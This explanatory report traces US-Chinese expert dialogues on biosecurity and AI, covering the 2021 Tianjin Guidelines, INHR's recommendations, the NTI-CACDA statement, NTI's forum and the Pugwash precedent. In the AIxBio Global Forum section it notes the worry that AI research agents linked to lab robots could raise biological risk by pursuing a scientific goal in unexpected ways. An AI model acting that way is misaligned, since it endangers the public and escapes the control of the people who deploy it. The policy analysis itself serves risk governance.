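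Disagreements are harder to find, partly because the report summarises each talk in a paragraph and does not record who objected to what. The two diplomats held similar views. Lyu Xiaodong of the Chinese foreign ministry said that science depends on collaboration and that the current level of collaboration was unsatisfactory. Christopher Park of the State Department also wanted more cooperation, but his complaint was that countries shared too little information about the risks of synthetic biology. He also said that frameworks like the Biological Weapons Convention could not deal with those risks.

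The speakers were fairly open about problems at home. Sun Youhai, dean of Tianjin University's law school, said China's enforcement of its rules needed to improve, and cited the scientist who altered two human embryos in China in 2018 in defiance of regulations. James Le Duc, who ran a high-security laboratory in Texas, said human error was the greatest source of risk.

Two Americans raised harder questions. Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins centre, asked whether states have a right to know when another state is doing work that could lead to the uncontrolled spread of a lethal pathogen. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, thought some experiments were too dangerous for anyone to do, and wanted governments to consider which ones. The report gives no Chinese reply to either. The guidelines the two centres later wrote do not include a right to know or list any forbidden experiments.

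The organisers did not mention that the two countries were competing in synthetic biology, but Inglesby acknowledged it to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, according to CGTN's *U.S., Chinese scientists call for collaboration to ensure biosafety, biosecurity* (2019). He added that the countries had more interests in common, and that keeping the technology safe was "hard to do from a distance". Zhang told Xinhua that a new field needed new rules, which no single country could make.

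AI barely came up, and the report mentions it only in a remark that Ginkgo Bioworks, an American company, combined machine learning with synthetic biology to make its products. The two centres hoped to meet again in China in 2020, but their next recorded collaboration took place online, after the Covid-19 pandemic had begun.

### From a treaty paper to the Tianjin Guidelines

The idea of a code of conduct for biologists is older than the exchange. In 2006 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed that such codes help scientists understand how others might misuse their work, but they could not agree on a common one. Xue blames this on distrust between states, differences between rich and poor countries, and American reluctance after the verification talks failed in 2001. A voluntary code was both attractive and weak because governments gave up nothing by supporting it.

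China proposed a model code in 2015, with Pakistan as co-sponsor. Scholars at the Tianjin centre wrote a fuller version, which the two governments submitted to the treaty's Eighth Review Conference in 2016 and revised in 2018.

That June the Chinese foreign ministry, the treaty's small support unit and Tianjin University held a workshop on the code in Tianjin. According to *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* (Wang, Song and Zhang, 2021), Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia who chaired a meeting of the treaty's members that year, suggested the name "Tianjin" to recognise the hosts. The name therefore predates both the current text and any known drafting work by Johns Hopkins.

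Joint drafting began in January 2021, or at the end of 2020 according to Yin, in *Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University Join Hands*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* names three models:

- the Chinese and Pakistani draft code;
- the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which chemists wrote after the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention commissioned them in 2015;
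- a 2005 statement on biosecurity from the InterAcademy Partnership.

The three organisations sent their draft to outside experts and discussed it with them online on 8 April and 26 May. They finished in June.

The number of countries involved is unclear. Johns Hopkins's slides list 21 experts from 15 countries at the April workshop, and a press statement from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) gives 16 countries for the two workshops. But Gronvall, Cicero and colleagues (2022), in *Developing Ethical Guidelines for Practitioners in the Life Sciences*, a conference poster from the same team, give 21 countries, as does Tianjin University. Someone may have mistaken the number of experts for the number of countries. Xue mentions more than 30 rounds of consultation, which probably include many exchanges besides the two workshops.

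#### The InterAcademy Partnership

Xue writes that the partnership joined to balance Chinese and American thinking on biosecurity and to bring in the views of other scientists. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* credits the partnership's coordinator, Peter McGrath, with a key role in drafting and editing the guidelines, and mentions the work of Iqbal Parker, a South African member of its biosecurity group.

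The partnership then endorsed the guidelines, on 7 or 8 July 2021 depending on the account. One of its committees reviewed the text, and its steering committee approved it on behalf of the member academies. By contrast, more than 60 national academies endorsed the partnership's own 2005 statement. The 2021 endorsement was still useful, but the partnership had co-written the guidelines.

#### The two governments

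Both centres say they had support from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. The InterAcademy Partnership more cautiously describes "close liaison". The American support probably included money, because the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* lists a State Department office as the project's supporter. Wang, Song and Zhang acknowledge grants from a Chinese state research programme. Neither government signed the guidelines or promised to follow them.

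The support is notable mainly because it came in 2021, when the two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19. Zha argued that the American role should calm suspicions that Beijing was scheming. Xue's article gives some grounds for those suspicions, since it says that China used the talks to build its positions and values into the text. But the finished principles contain little that is distinctively Chinese, and the American co-authors were content to promote them. *The Biological Weapons Convention should endorse the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* (Gronvall, Wang and colleagues, 2022) asked the treaty's members to adopt the principles, which China had already requested in Geneva.

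### The ten principles

The preamble to the ten principles warns that advances in biology could be used to develop weapons, and invites scientists, research institutions and governments to adopt whichever elements of the guidelines suit them. The aim is to prevent misuse "without hindering beneficial outcomes".

| Principle | What scientists or institutions should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Ethical standards | Respect human life, use biology for peaceful purposes, and guard against malicious misuse, including harm to the environment |
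| 2. Laws and norms | Know and obey the relevant laws and treaties, including the ban on biological weapons, and help to improve legislation |
| 3. Responsible conduct of research | Act with integrity, be aware that biology could be turned to weapons, and protect biological products, data, expertise and equipment from misuse |
| 4. Respect for research participants | Protect the welfare of people and other living things in experiments |
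| 5. Research process management | Identify and manage risks, consider biosecurity at every stage, and set up oversight |
| 6. Education and training | Keep the profession trained in laws and norms, with regular ethics teaching and advice from the social sciences |
| 7. Research findings dissemination | Weigh the benefits of publishing against the possible harm |
| 8. Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks honestly, and work together against misuse of biological knowledge, tools and technologies |
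| 9. Role of institutions | As laboratories, funders or regulators, monitor risks and keep expertise, equipment and facilities from harmful use |
| 10. International cooperation | Collaborate on peaceful research, share good practice, and help others respond to biological threats |

Most of the code is ordinary research ethics. The weapons ban appears directly in the second principle, and under the third, scientists should remember that their work could contribute to weapons. Almost every duty is worded as a "should", and the preamble only encourages people to adopt the code. There is no penalty for ignoring it, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance.

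Gjorgjinski had told the 2019 meeting that codes can be aspirational, stating ideals; educational, giving advice; or enforceable, backed by rules. Xue uses the same scheme, calls the Tianjin code aspirational, and accepts that codes often fail because nobody enforces them. Xue proposes that each country write its own detailed rules and put some of the prohibitions into law. The code's loose wording made it easier for very different countries to accept, but left the hard decisions to national authorities.

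The Chinese and English versions seem to match closely where the wording matters most. In the fourth principle there is a small difference, as the Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy's *科学家生物安全行为准则天津指南* (2021) has "rights" and the English has "welfare". Xue's summary is stricter about publication than the English text. Xue writes that scientists must restrict or ban the spread of results that non-state actors could abuse, whereas the English version of the seventh principle is only a request that they "strike a balance".

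The subject also differs in scope between the two languages, because the Chinese term in the guidelines' title, *shengwu anquan*, covers both biosafety and biosecurity. China's biosecurity law uses the term broadly, including for epidemics, invasive species and drug-resistant microbes. The InterAcademy Partnership says the guidelines concentrate on deliberate misuse, though it considers accidents equally important.

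### Applying the principles to a biological AI model

The guidelines do not mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or software. Several of the principles would still apply to someone who builds or uses an AI model for biology, because the term "scientists" covers anyone whose work "includes biological science", in companies as well as universities, and the people who fund, manage and oversee that work.

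Suppose a laboratory wants to train a genome language model, the kind of system that worried the London scientists in 2026, on data that includes the sequences of dangerous viruses. The third principle applies to the laboratory's first decision, which data to collect, because it lists data among the things to protect from misuse. Under the fifth, the team would consider biosecurity before training and again during testing and release, and its university would set up some form of oversight. The ninth applies to the university and to whoever pays for the computers.

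The seventh principle matters when the laboratory wants to share the model. The drafters had scientific papers in mind, since they wrote of "research findings" and of journals. But the same weighing of benefit and harm would make sense for an open-weight release, where the stakes are higher because a downloaded model can do some of the work that a paper leaves to its reader. The eighth principle's reference to "tools" supports this reading. The principles on laws and training would apply to the laboratory's scientists as they do to any other biologist.

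A researcher who only uses such a model, say to design a protein, has lighter duties. These are to know that the results could be misused, to manage the risk of the experiment and to think before publishing. Someone who wants to build a weapon will ignore the code of conduct, so it does more to prevent carelessness than to stop an attacker.

It is much less clear whether the principles cover the makers of general chatbots. An engineer who trains a chatbot on much of the internet probably would not count as a scientist under the definition, because that work is hardly biology, even though the chatbot may be able to answer questions about viruses. A company biologist who tests the chatbot for dangerous knowledge probably would count.

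Even where the Tianjin principles apply, they leave out what an AI developer would most need to know: how dangerous a capability must be before a team should hold a model back, which tests to run, and who makes the final decision. The later Beijing statement sets a limit on what an AI system should be able to do, whereas the Tianjin principles describe how people should behave. Both texts leave the measurement of dangerous capabilities to others.

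### What the two centres have done on AI

The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres do not appear to have published their own joint statement on AI. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists its work on AI and biology from late 2023 to June 2026 on its *AIxBio* page. Most of the policy documents there respond to US agencies or comment on American policy, and none of the listed titles is a joint text with Tianjin.

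Tianjin University still mainly promotes the older guidelines. Zhang recommended them in a lecture in November 2025, and the summary by AI-HSS (2025), an institute at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, does not mention AI risks. Zhang has also signed the NTI statement on AI and the life sciences as an individual.

Both centres have, however, endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, launched in December 2025. The text came out of a dialogue on military AI that INHR runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A working group on AI and biology began meeting in May 2024, in Thailand, the United States and online, and continued through 2025 in Geneva and Shanghai. CNAS experts helped draft the recommendations, but CNAS does not endorse texts as an institution.

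Fifteen organisations from several countries, including Concordia AI and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, endorsed one version of the recommendations. The copy that INHR posted on the United Nations' meetings site also lists St Petersburg State University. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres were two of many endorsers, and their endorsements do not show how much of the text either wrote.

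The recommendations cover what the guidelines leave out. All 20 are addressed to governments, and they apply to both general AI models and models trained mainly on biological data. They focus on harms severe enough to have a global impact. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has set similar priorities and wants governments to deal first with AI that could help someone bring back a dangerous extinct virus or create a new pathogen capable of starting a pandemic.

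Among other things, governments should:

- set standards for testing models before release, with thresholds based on what a model can do;
- make the most important tests routine, and decide what follows when one finds a dangerous capability;
- build their own capacity for red-teaming, in which experts try to draw harmful output from a model;
- test AI models together with the robots and other tools that people connect to them;
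- designate one institution as the contact point for other governments on AI and biology.

Testing an AI model can itself be dangerous, because a red team might make a pathogen in a laboratory to find out whether the model's design for it works. INHR advises governments to prevent this and to develop safe substitute experiments, though testers would then have to judge the worst cases indirectly.

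The Tianjin Guidelines appear once, in a footnote to the fourth recommendation, which is that governments involve companies in writing future rules, including codes of conduct. The footnote calls the guidelines "a useful example and precedent". This is the clearest link between the 2021 code and the later work on AI, but it is a modest one, because the rest of the text recommends tests, regulations and institutions, which a code of conduct cannot supply.

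The wording is weaker on open-weight models, where the signatories' interests may differ most. They ask governments only to "consider" when it might be right to regulate these models, and whether to limit access to models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. They are firmer on nucleic acid synthesis screening, saying that governments should establish policies that cover the companies that make DNA and RNA, their customers, and the manufacturers of desktop machines that let a laboratory make its own.

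## American and Chinese biosecurity experts on AI, 2024 to 2026

Chinese and American specialists published three texts on AI and biology between July 2025 and February 2026. One was INHR's recommendations. The other two were statements that came through NTI, the Washington non-profit. NTI wrote one jointly with CACDA, the Chinese arms control association, and gathered signatures from many countries for the other, which was linked to its AIxBio (AI and biology) Global Forum.

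### Three meetings between NTI and CACDA

NTI and CACDA first convened their Track II dialogue online on 2 April 2024, three weeks after the AI scientists met in Beijing. More than 20 Chinese and American experts from universities, companies and non-governmental organisations took part, according to NTI (2024). Dai Huaicheng, CACDA's secretary-general, and Jaime Yassif, who ran NTI's biological programmes, spoke. The group spent part of the meeting defining key terms, which was probably necessary because *shengwu anquan* is broader than the English "biosecurity". They also compared ways of governing dual-use research. NTI's short account does not mention AI.

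AI was on the agenda by the second meeting, also held online, on 14 and 15 January 2025. NTI (2025) lists four themes: oversight of dual-use research, screening of DNA orders, safeguards for AI in the life sciences, and training for young biosecurity specialists. The only outcome NTI reported was that participants were interested in working together. Dai and Yassif hoped to bring the group to Beijing in the second half of the year, and it met there in November.

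NTI names only the two co-chairs in its accounts, so outsiders cannot tell which institutes or companies the other participants came from, or how close they were to their governments.

### The seven points of February 2026

Three months after the Beijing meeting, NTI and CACDA called on "the international community" to do seven things:

1. Treat the prevention of non-state misuse of biology as a shared priority, and cooperate more on it.
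2. Join international efforts to assess new biological risks, including those from AI, and to find practical solutions.
3. Invest in biosecurity innovation, including technical guardrails against the misuse of AI in biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of customers, "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices".
5. Support experts in jointly writing standards for the oversight of dual-use research, which governments could use as a reference.
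6. Develop national and international frameworks against mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural living things.
7. Keep investing in the next generation of specialists through exchanges, workshops and joint training.

Four of the seven correspond to the themes of January 2025. The priority on non-state actors, the joint assessment of risks and the passage on mirror life are new, at least compared with what the organisers had previously made public.

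Dai and Yassif each signed as an officer of an organisation, whereas the AI scientists of IDAIS signed for themselves. The other participants in the dialogue did not sign. NTI and CACDA report "significant agreement" on the nature of the risks but don't say where the experts disagreed. NTI says the dialogue will continue. In its announcement, it calls Yassif the "then-vice president", so she had left that post by the time NTI wrote or last edited the page. The dialogue may therefore have to continue without one of its two co-chairs, which matters because Track II channels depend heavily on personal acquaintance.

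#### Non-state actors only

NTI and CACDA describe the task as preventing non-state actors "from misusing modern biology", which would not cover a government that built a biological weapon. Although both organisations work on arms control, their text does not use the word "weapon" or mention the Biological Weapons Convention.

The restriction to terrorists probably exists because either government can support measures against them without admitting anything about its own laboratories or asking about the other's. But the restriction leaves out state weapons programmes like the Soviet Union's, although the Biological Weapons Convention was written to stop them.

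NTI and CACDA reaffirm that mirror organisms "should never be created", and they make no exception for governments. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and biologists fear that the immune defences of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise one. The prohibition is the closest their text comes to one of the Beijing red lines. It is also much easier to apply than the Beijing line on weapons, because checking whether a laboratory has made a mirror bacterium does not require measuring how much AI has increased someone's ability to build a weapon.

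#### Screening under two sets of laws

The fourth point is the most specific. The word "mandatory" means a legal duty to screen, but the reference to domestic laws lets each government decide what that duty is. When ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, examined the subject in 2026, neither country had a national screening requirement.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the details to each country. ChinaTalk distinguishes contingent from demonstrated cooperation. In contingent cooperation, as in most arms control, each side restrains itself only if the other does, and a side that cheats gains an advantage. In demonstrated cooperation, each side does something it wants to do anyway and lets the other see the evidence. DNA screening is demonstrated cooperation because a country that checks its own DNA companies is safer even if the other country does nothing. Each side could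 report how many orders its companies screen, without inspectors or a treaty.

Under separate national laws, a buyer could still order fragments of a dangerous sequence from companies in several countries, so that no company saw the whole. ChinaTalk accepts that closing this loophole may eventually require governments to share information directly, which is more than NTI and CACDA ask for. NTI and CACDA also propose no common minimum standards, such as which pathogens should trigger a review or what a customer must prove. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so weak rules in either China or the United States would undermine strict rules in the other.

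#### What the two organisations agreed about AI

The text gives little detail about AI. "Technical guardrails" could mean refusal training, data filtering, identity checks or many other things. NTI and CACDA do not call for testing AI models before release or mention open-weight models.

NTI's own paper is more precise than its statement with CACDA. It proposes managed access, under which only validated users could use the biological AI models that add to the danger. The London signatories asked for something similar. The statement with CACDA does not include managed access, perhaps because the Chinese side would not accept it, or only because the authors wanted to keep the text to two pages.

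### From military AI to biology: the INHR and CNAS dialogue

The dialogue that produced INHR's recommendations is mainly about the safety of AI in military systems. INHR and CNAS, a Washington think tank, call it trilateral because it has American, Chinese and international participants. INHR says the participants come from 13 countries, including Russia, India and the United Kingdom, and are retired generals, diplomats, technical experts and people from private companies.

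Members of the working group on AI and biology took part as individuals, and INHR cautions that the text does not necessarily reflect all their views. INHR's experts developed the text, and organisations then decided whether to endorse it. Four of the endorsers are based wholly or partly in mainland China: the Tianjin centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Neither NTI nor CACDA appears on the published lists, although CACDA had run a session on AI and biology with INHR. Perhaps both preferred to wait for their own statement, which appeared two months later.

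INHR launched the recommendations on 12 December 2025 at a 45-minute event in the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters. The venue gave them publicity but no official standing. The invitation, INHR's *Mitigating Risks from AI x Biosecurity* (2025), lists four speakers: Zhang Weiwen of the Tianjin centre, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins centre, Lieutenant General R. S. Panwar of the United Service Institution of India, and INHR's Eric Richardson as moderator. The Tianjin and Johns Hopkins centres, the partners behind the 2021 code of conduct, also co-sponsored the event and so again appeared together before diplomats.

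Another copy from INHR has a different list of endorsers. It omits St Petersburg State University, the only Russian endorser, and adds Pour Demain, a group in Belgium and Switzerland, and AI Safety Asia, based in Hong Kong. This copy is probably later, since it corrects a small punctuation error. INHR does not explain the omission.

#### Recommendations on institutions, intelligence and the treaty

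Besides its proposals on model testing and synthesis screening, INHR suggests that investors could make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups. It says governments should consider requiring good safety practices if competition keeps companies from adopting them voluntarily. It also recommends that each country have a national policy framework, which could guide regulators and help intelligence and counterterrorism agencies.

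INHR also wants governments to share information about AI-related biological threats. This goes well beyond what NTI and CACDA signed, because it could mean that Washington or Beijing tells the other about suspects on its own territory. ChinaTalk considers information about flagged DNA orders too sensitive to share as a first step and expects each country to deal with its own suspicious customers privately.

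INHR's text is also the only one of the three that asks governments to act on the Biological Weapons Convention. It asks them to "reaffirm and strengthen" the norm against creating biological weapons, and to consider a mechanism that would give the treaty's members scientific advice on the risks from AI. The norm applies above all to states, so the first request concerns what governments themselves might do. The mechanism would keep members informed about what AI had made possible, but would not check what they had done.

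None of the 20 recommendations limits what armed forces may do with biological AI, which is the most surprising omission given where the dialogue started. The generals in the dialogue may have discussed the subject, but INHR's text addresses malicious users and harmful research accidents.

INHR asks governments to "require" regular tests for the most dangerous capabilities, but it introduces its list of 20 measures by recommending only that governments "consider" them. A government that considered and rejected all 20 would still have done what the endorsers asked.

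### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI's forum brings together experts and policymakers from many countries. Two technical working groups support it, one on AI tools for biological design and the other on forecasting and assessing risks. They pass their work to the full forum for discussion, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*.

*Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI and the Life Sciences*, a statement from the AIxBio Global Forum, came out in July 2025 with 40 signatories. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Zhang Weiwen of the Tianjin centre, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI were the three from Chinese organisations. The others included Yoshua Bengio, Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, the Harvard geneticist George Church, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand. One signatory worked for Anthropic and another for Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. The forum later reissued the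 statement with three more signatories, including Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

Most of the text explains the danger. The signatories wrote that AI could already design single molecules, such as toxins or the proteins of a pathogen. They described the design of complete genomes for viruses or bacteria as a future capability. Nine months later, the scientists in London wrote that genome language models had "already generated novel viable organisms". The two groups may have defined design differently, but the contrast suggests that such descriptions go out of date quickly.

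The signatories also worried about AI agents built for scientific research, which were starting to connect with laboratory robots. Someone could use such an agent to make a weapon, or the agent could raise the risk unintentionally by pursuing a scientific goal in an unexpected way. They wrote that if AI weakened defences such as disease surveillance, medicines and synthesis screening, it might increase the "perceived tactical utility" of biological weapons. That phrase suggests use by armed forces as much as by terrorists, although the signatories did not name any state.

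#### How it differs from a bilateral text

Yao, Zhang and Tse agreed to the forum's statement as individuals, along with people from Nigeria, India, South Korea, Norway and elsewhere. There was no Chinese delegation, and the statement does not describe China and the United States as having any special responsibility. Anyone else who agreed with it could write to NTI and ask to sign.

The NTI–CACDA statement reveals more about the relationship between the two countries because either organisation could have refused any sentence in it. One Chinese and one American organisation were therefore both willing to defend each of its seven points in public. The forum's statement shows only that some prominent Chinese scientists share the concerns of their foreign colleagues. However, it describes the dangers of AI in far more detail, perhaps because two sides did not have to negotiate every clause.

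The experts asked governments, companies, universities and funders to work together on governance and technical guardrails, and put their recommended actions in a separate announcement.

#### A working group for the people who test models

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI set up a working group as part of the forum's work. Its members come from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities. SecureBio, an American non-profit, gives the group technical advice.

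The group's main job is to make test results comparable. Two testers can report different scores for the same model because one gave it more tools or more time to reason. Even choosing "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change a score, and testers do not always report which they used. The group plans to produce common terms, a shared research agenda and a template for reporting results.

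The most interesting item on the group's programme is an exercise in which all participants receive the same test result, real or invented, and decide what they would do about the model. If the Chinese and Western participants reach different decisions, the group will try to work out whether they read the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or had different thresholds for action. No earlier joint text on AI and biology set up such a comparison.

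NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) allows participants to discuss only information that is already lawfully public, so a Chinese laboratory cannot show an American one its unpublished test questions or results. The Chatham House Rule applies, and NTI does not publish the membership. The group will not test or certify any model, audit a company's safety policy, or decide on a release. The document's restrictions on "technical data" and "technology" resemble the language of American export controls, and those controls probably explain some of the restrictions. The group can still discuss methods, and any recommendations it makes will be voluntary.

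### Six texts compared

The table sets the three newer texts beside the Tianjin Guidelines and the IDAIS statements from Beijing and London.

| Text | Weapons covered | State programmes | Model testing | DNA and RNA screening | Open-weight models | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin Guidelines, July 2021 | Biological | Not named, but scientists should obey the ban on biological weapons | None | None | None; scientists should weigh the risks of publishing | None |
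| IDAIS-Beijing, March 2024 | All weapons of mass destruction | Not named, but "actors" could include states | Developers must show that models will not cross the red lines | None | Not named; governments could stop dangerous models from spreading | Access to markets depends on an international audit |
| AIxBio Global Forum, July 2025 | Biological | Not named | None | No proposal, but a warning that AI could defeat it | None | None |
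| INHR, December 2025 | Biological | Governments should reaffirm the norm against biological weapons | Common standards, regular tests and government red-teaming | Policies for manufacturers, customers and makers of desktop machines | Governments should consider limits on some models | Left to each government |
| NTI–CACDA, February 2026 | None named; misuse of biology | Outside its scope | None; joint assessment of risks | Mandatory, under each country's own laws | None | National law, for screening only |
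| IDAIS-London, April 2026 | Biological, with cyberattacks as a separate subject | Outside its scope | Governments test for uplift, with early access to the riskiest systems | Mandatory and coordinated between countries | Developers filter dangerous data before training | A legal compact for cyber capabilities only |

All six texts are voluntary. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the draft behind the Tianjin Guidelines as "a model, voluntary code of conduct", and nothing written since then has been more binding. All six also include a commitment, with slightly different wording, that safety measures should preserve the benefits of biology or AI. This commitment requires little and probably makes the texts more acceptable to companies and governments.

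The agreement between the six texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people and organisations were behind them. Yao and Bengio founded IDAIS and signed the forum's statement. Yassif signed that statement and the one with CACDA. Zhang's centre helped write the Tianjin Guidelines and endorsed INHR's recommendations. The points common to all six are the views of a fairly small group, and the texts don't show how widely scientists in either country share them.

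#### What the authors avoided

State weapons programmes are the clearest omission. Nobody accused a government of having one or asked for inspections of biological laboratories. Only two texts are limited to non-state actors, and both are from 2026.

Read literally, the earlier texts also cover government work. *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021) defines scientists to include researchers in "the public and private sectors", so the duty to obey the ban on biological weapons would apply to a biologist in a military laboratory. The Beijing line goes much further. IDAIS signatories ruled out AI that would substantially help "actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, and they did not exempt governments. Read literally, the line would stop China, the United States and every other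 nuclear power from using such AI to design warheads. The text does not discuss this consequence, and it is doubtful that all the signatories intended it.

None of the documents gives a number for how much help from an AI system is too much. INHR wants thresholds based on capability, and the London signatories want tests for "meaningful uplift", but both leave others to set the level.

Over time the demands became narrower and more practical. The Beijing signatories wanted to cover every weapon of mass destruction and to close markets to countries with inadequate rules. In 2026 both the London scientists and the NTI–CACDA co-chairs concentrated on misuse by non-state actors. The London scientists put cyberattacks first and biology second, while the co-chairs dealt only with biology. Both groups called for mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders, which neither the Tianjin nor the Beijing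 text had mentioned. Part of the change may reflect who was writing, since biosecurity experts had long favoured screening and AI scientists had less reason to consider it. But the London and Beijing texts came from the same series, so the AI scientists also moved towards screening.

The texts are weakest on open-weight models. The London signatories, whose statement Tsinghua AIR published in full, wanted to limit dangerous biological capabilities to validated users until wider defences mature. But for open-weight models in biology, they prioritised only data filtering, research into other safeguards and the protection of pathogen datasets. INHR asks governments to consider limits, and the text that CACDA signed does not mention the subject. Economic interest may partly explain this. ChinaTalk notes that China's AI industry relies more on open models than the American one does, so a strict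 rule would cost Chinese developers more. By contrast, the cost of screening falls mostly on companies that make DNA, and the largest suppliers in both countries already do some screening voluntarily.

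## Three views of what the statements are worth

Observers disagree about what the joint statements achieve. Some see them as preparation for agreements between governments. Others give them little weight because they aren't binding, and some of these critics fear that dialogue itself helps the other side. Some specialists would set aside broad red lines and concentrate on a few practical barriers to chemical and biological weapons. Much of the debate is about dialogue between China and the United States in general, so some arguments apply less well to the Beijing red lines.

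### Preparing the ground for governments

Scientists can help before governments are ready to negotiate by agreeing on what the important words mean and by continuing to talk when officials have stopped. Yoshua Bengio made a version of this argument after the Beijing meeting, saying in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the leading AI countries need to collaborate "to better understand and mitigate" the risks of very advanced AI.

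The South China Morning Post's *Nuclear weapons and poison pills* goes further and describes unofficial talks, known as Track II and Track 1.5, as a frequent preamble to formal negotiations. Xiaomeng Lu of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, who takes part in some of the Track II talks, told the newspaper in early 2024 that both sides wanted to prevent "unintended consequences".

Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which began in 2019, with helping to lay the groundwork for the Geneva government talks of May 2024. It adds that the unofficial dialogue continued after the government talks lapsed, and led to a 2026 Brookings report on a common understanding of AI risks from non-state actors.

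A participant in the 2024 talks in Thailand described to DefenseScoop (2024) how a discussion of accidents with military AI changed minds there. If one side's system destroyed the other's equipment by mistake, the other side would assume it was an attack unless the operators had done enough work on safety standards and transparency to prove otherwise. The participant called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese" and said they realised they would have to go beyond principles and discuss details. The example is concrete, but it is one side's account of what the other learned.

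Chinese experts also defend the unofficial talks. In *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, the Tsinghua scholars Xiao and Zhu expected military AI to be too sensitive for the officials who were about to meet, and concluded that Track II dialogues on it remained necessary. They suggested that experts could, for instance, work out a common way to classify how autonomous a weapon is. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing red lines, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had asked at Davos a month earlier for the official dialogue to resume.

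The timing makes it hard to credit the Beijing statement with the Geneva talks. According to the South China Morning Post, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in late January 2024 that the two governments had agreed to meet on AI within months. The scientists did not set out their red lines in Beijing until March. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began early enough to have helped, but that does not prove it did.

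The Geneva meeting was also tense. AP's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) reported that American officials complained of China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese side objected to American "restrictions and pressure". Unofficial talks may have helped prepare for the meeting, but they had not resolved the main grievances.

The evidence for the claim about shared terms is mixed. A Track II participant, writing in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* in May 2026, was struck by how differently the two sides still understood "AI safety". This is disappointing after years of meetings. But the Beijing signatories agreed on five specific dangers, in two languages, without first settling on a general definition of safety.

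### The Pugwash precedent

The IDAIS statement signed in Beijing cites a precedent from the depths of the Cold War, when "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". The obvious example is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries, including China, met in a Canadian fishing village. They came as individuals, talked in private and published a statement at the end, much as the IDAIS scientists do.

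Writers differ widely on how much Pugwash influenced the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned all but underground nuclear tests. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, Underwood (2009) calls Pugwash "instrumental" in the treaty and gives much of the credit to Rotblat, the physicist who ran the conferences. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits Pugwash only with "useful background roles" in this treaty and several others, including the Biological Weapons Convention.

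The *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, a funder's note on a survey of the historical writing, finds that historians associate Pugwash most with the test ban and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. People close to each negotiation credited Pugwash directly, as Jerome Wiesner did for the sealed seismic detectors. The note's author admits not having examined a detailed case.

Historians who have worked on the archives are more careful. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, conclude that Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments make policy, and may also have influenced policy directly. They find its achievements difficult to assess because Pugwash was an informal channel and many relevant records remain classified.

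They also point out that the political thaw after Stalin's death helped make the conferences possible by letting Soviet scientists travel. The same thaw could have made Soviet leaders more willing to sign treaties, so it is harder to tell whether the conferences led to the treaties.

#### From a statement to a study group

The fullest account for biological weapons is Perry Robinson's *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime* (1998). He had taken part in the work for about thirty years, so he was assessing his friends and himself, and he calls his conclusions "tentative and provisional".

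Pugwash's work on chemical and biological weapons began with a public statement, which 26 participants adopted unanimously at a meeting in August 1959. They called on every country to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons, and on governments to end official secrecy over the relevant research. They did not recommend further work by Pugwash, and no one did for another five years.

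Meanwhile, the conference statements had begun to cause trouble. At a 1961 meeting in Vermont, several Americans, including Henry Kissinger, would not endorse the final text. Perry Robinson suspects that the Pugwash leaders came to accept that political statements by eminent scientists "were not enough" on their own, because critics could always dismiss them as one-sided.

Pugwash set up a study group on biological warfare in 1964, with members from East, West and neutral countries. The group met seven times over the next five years. Its members planned trial inspections of laboratories in several parts of Europe and research on detecting germs quickly. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), a new body that Pugwash had helped to design, then took over much of the work.

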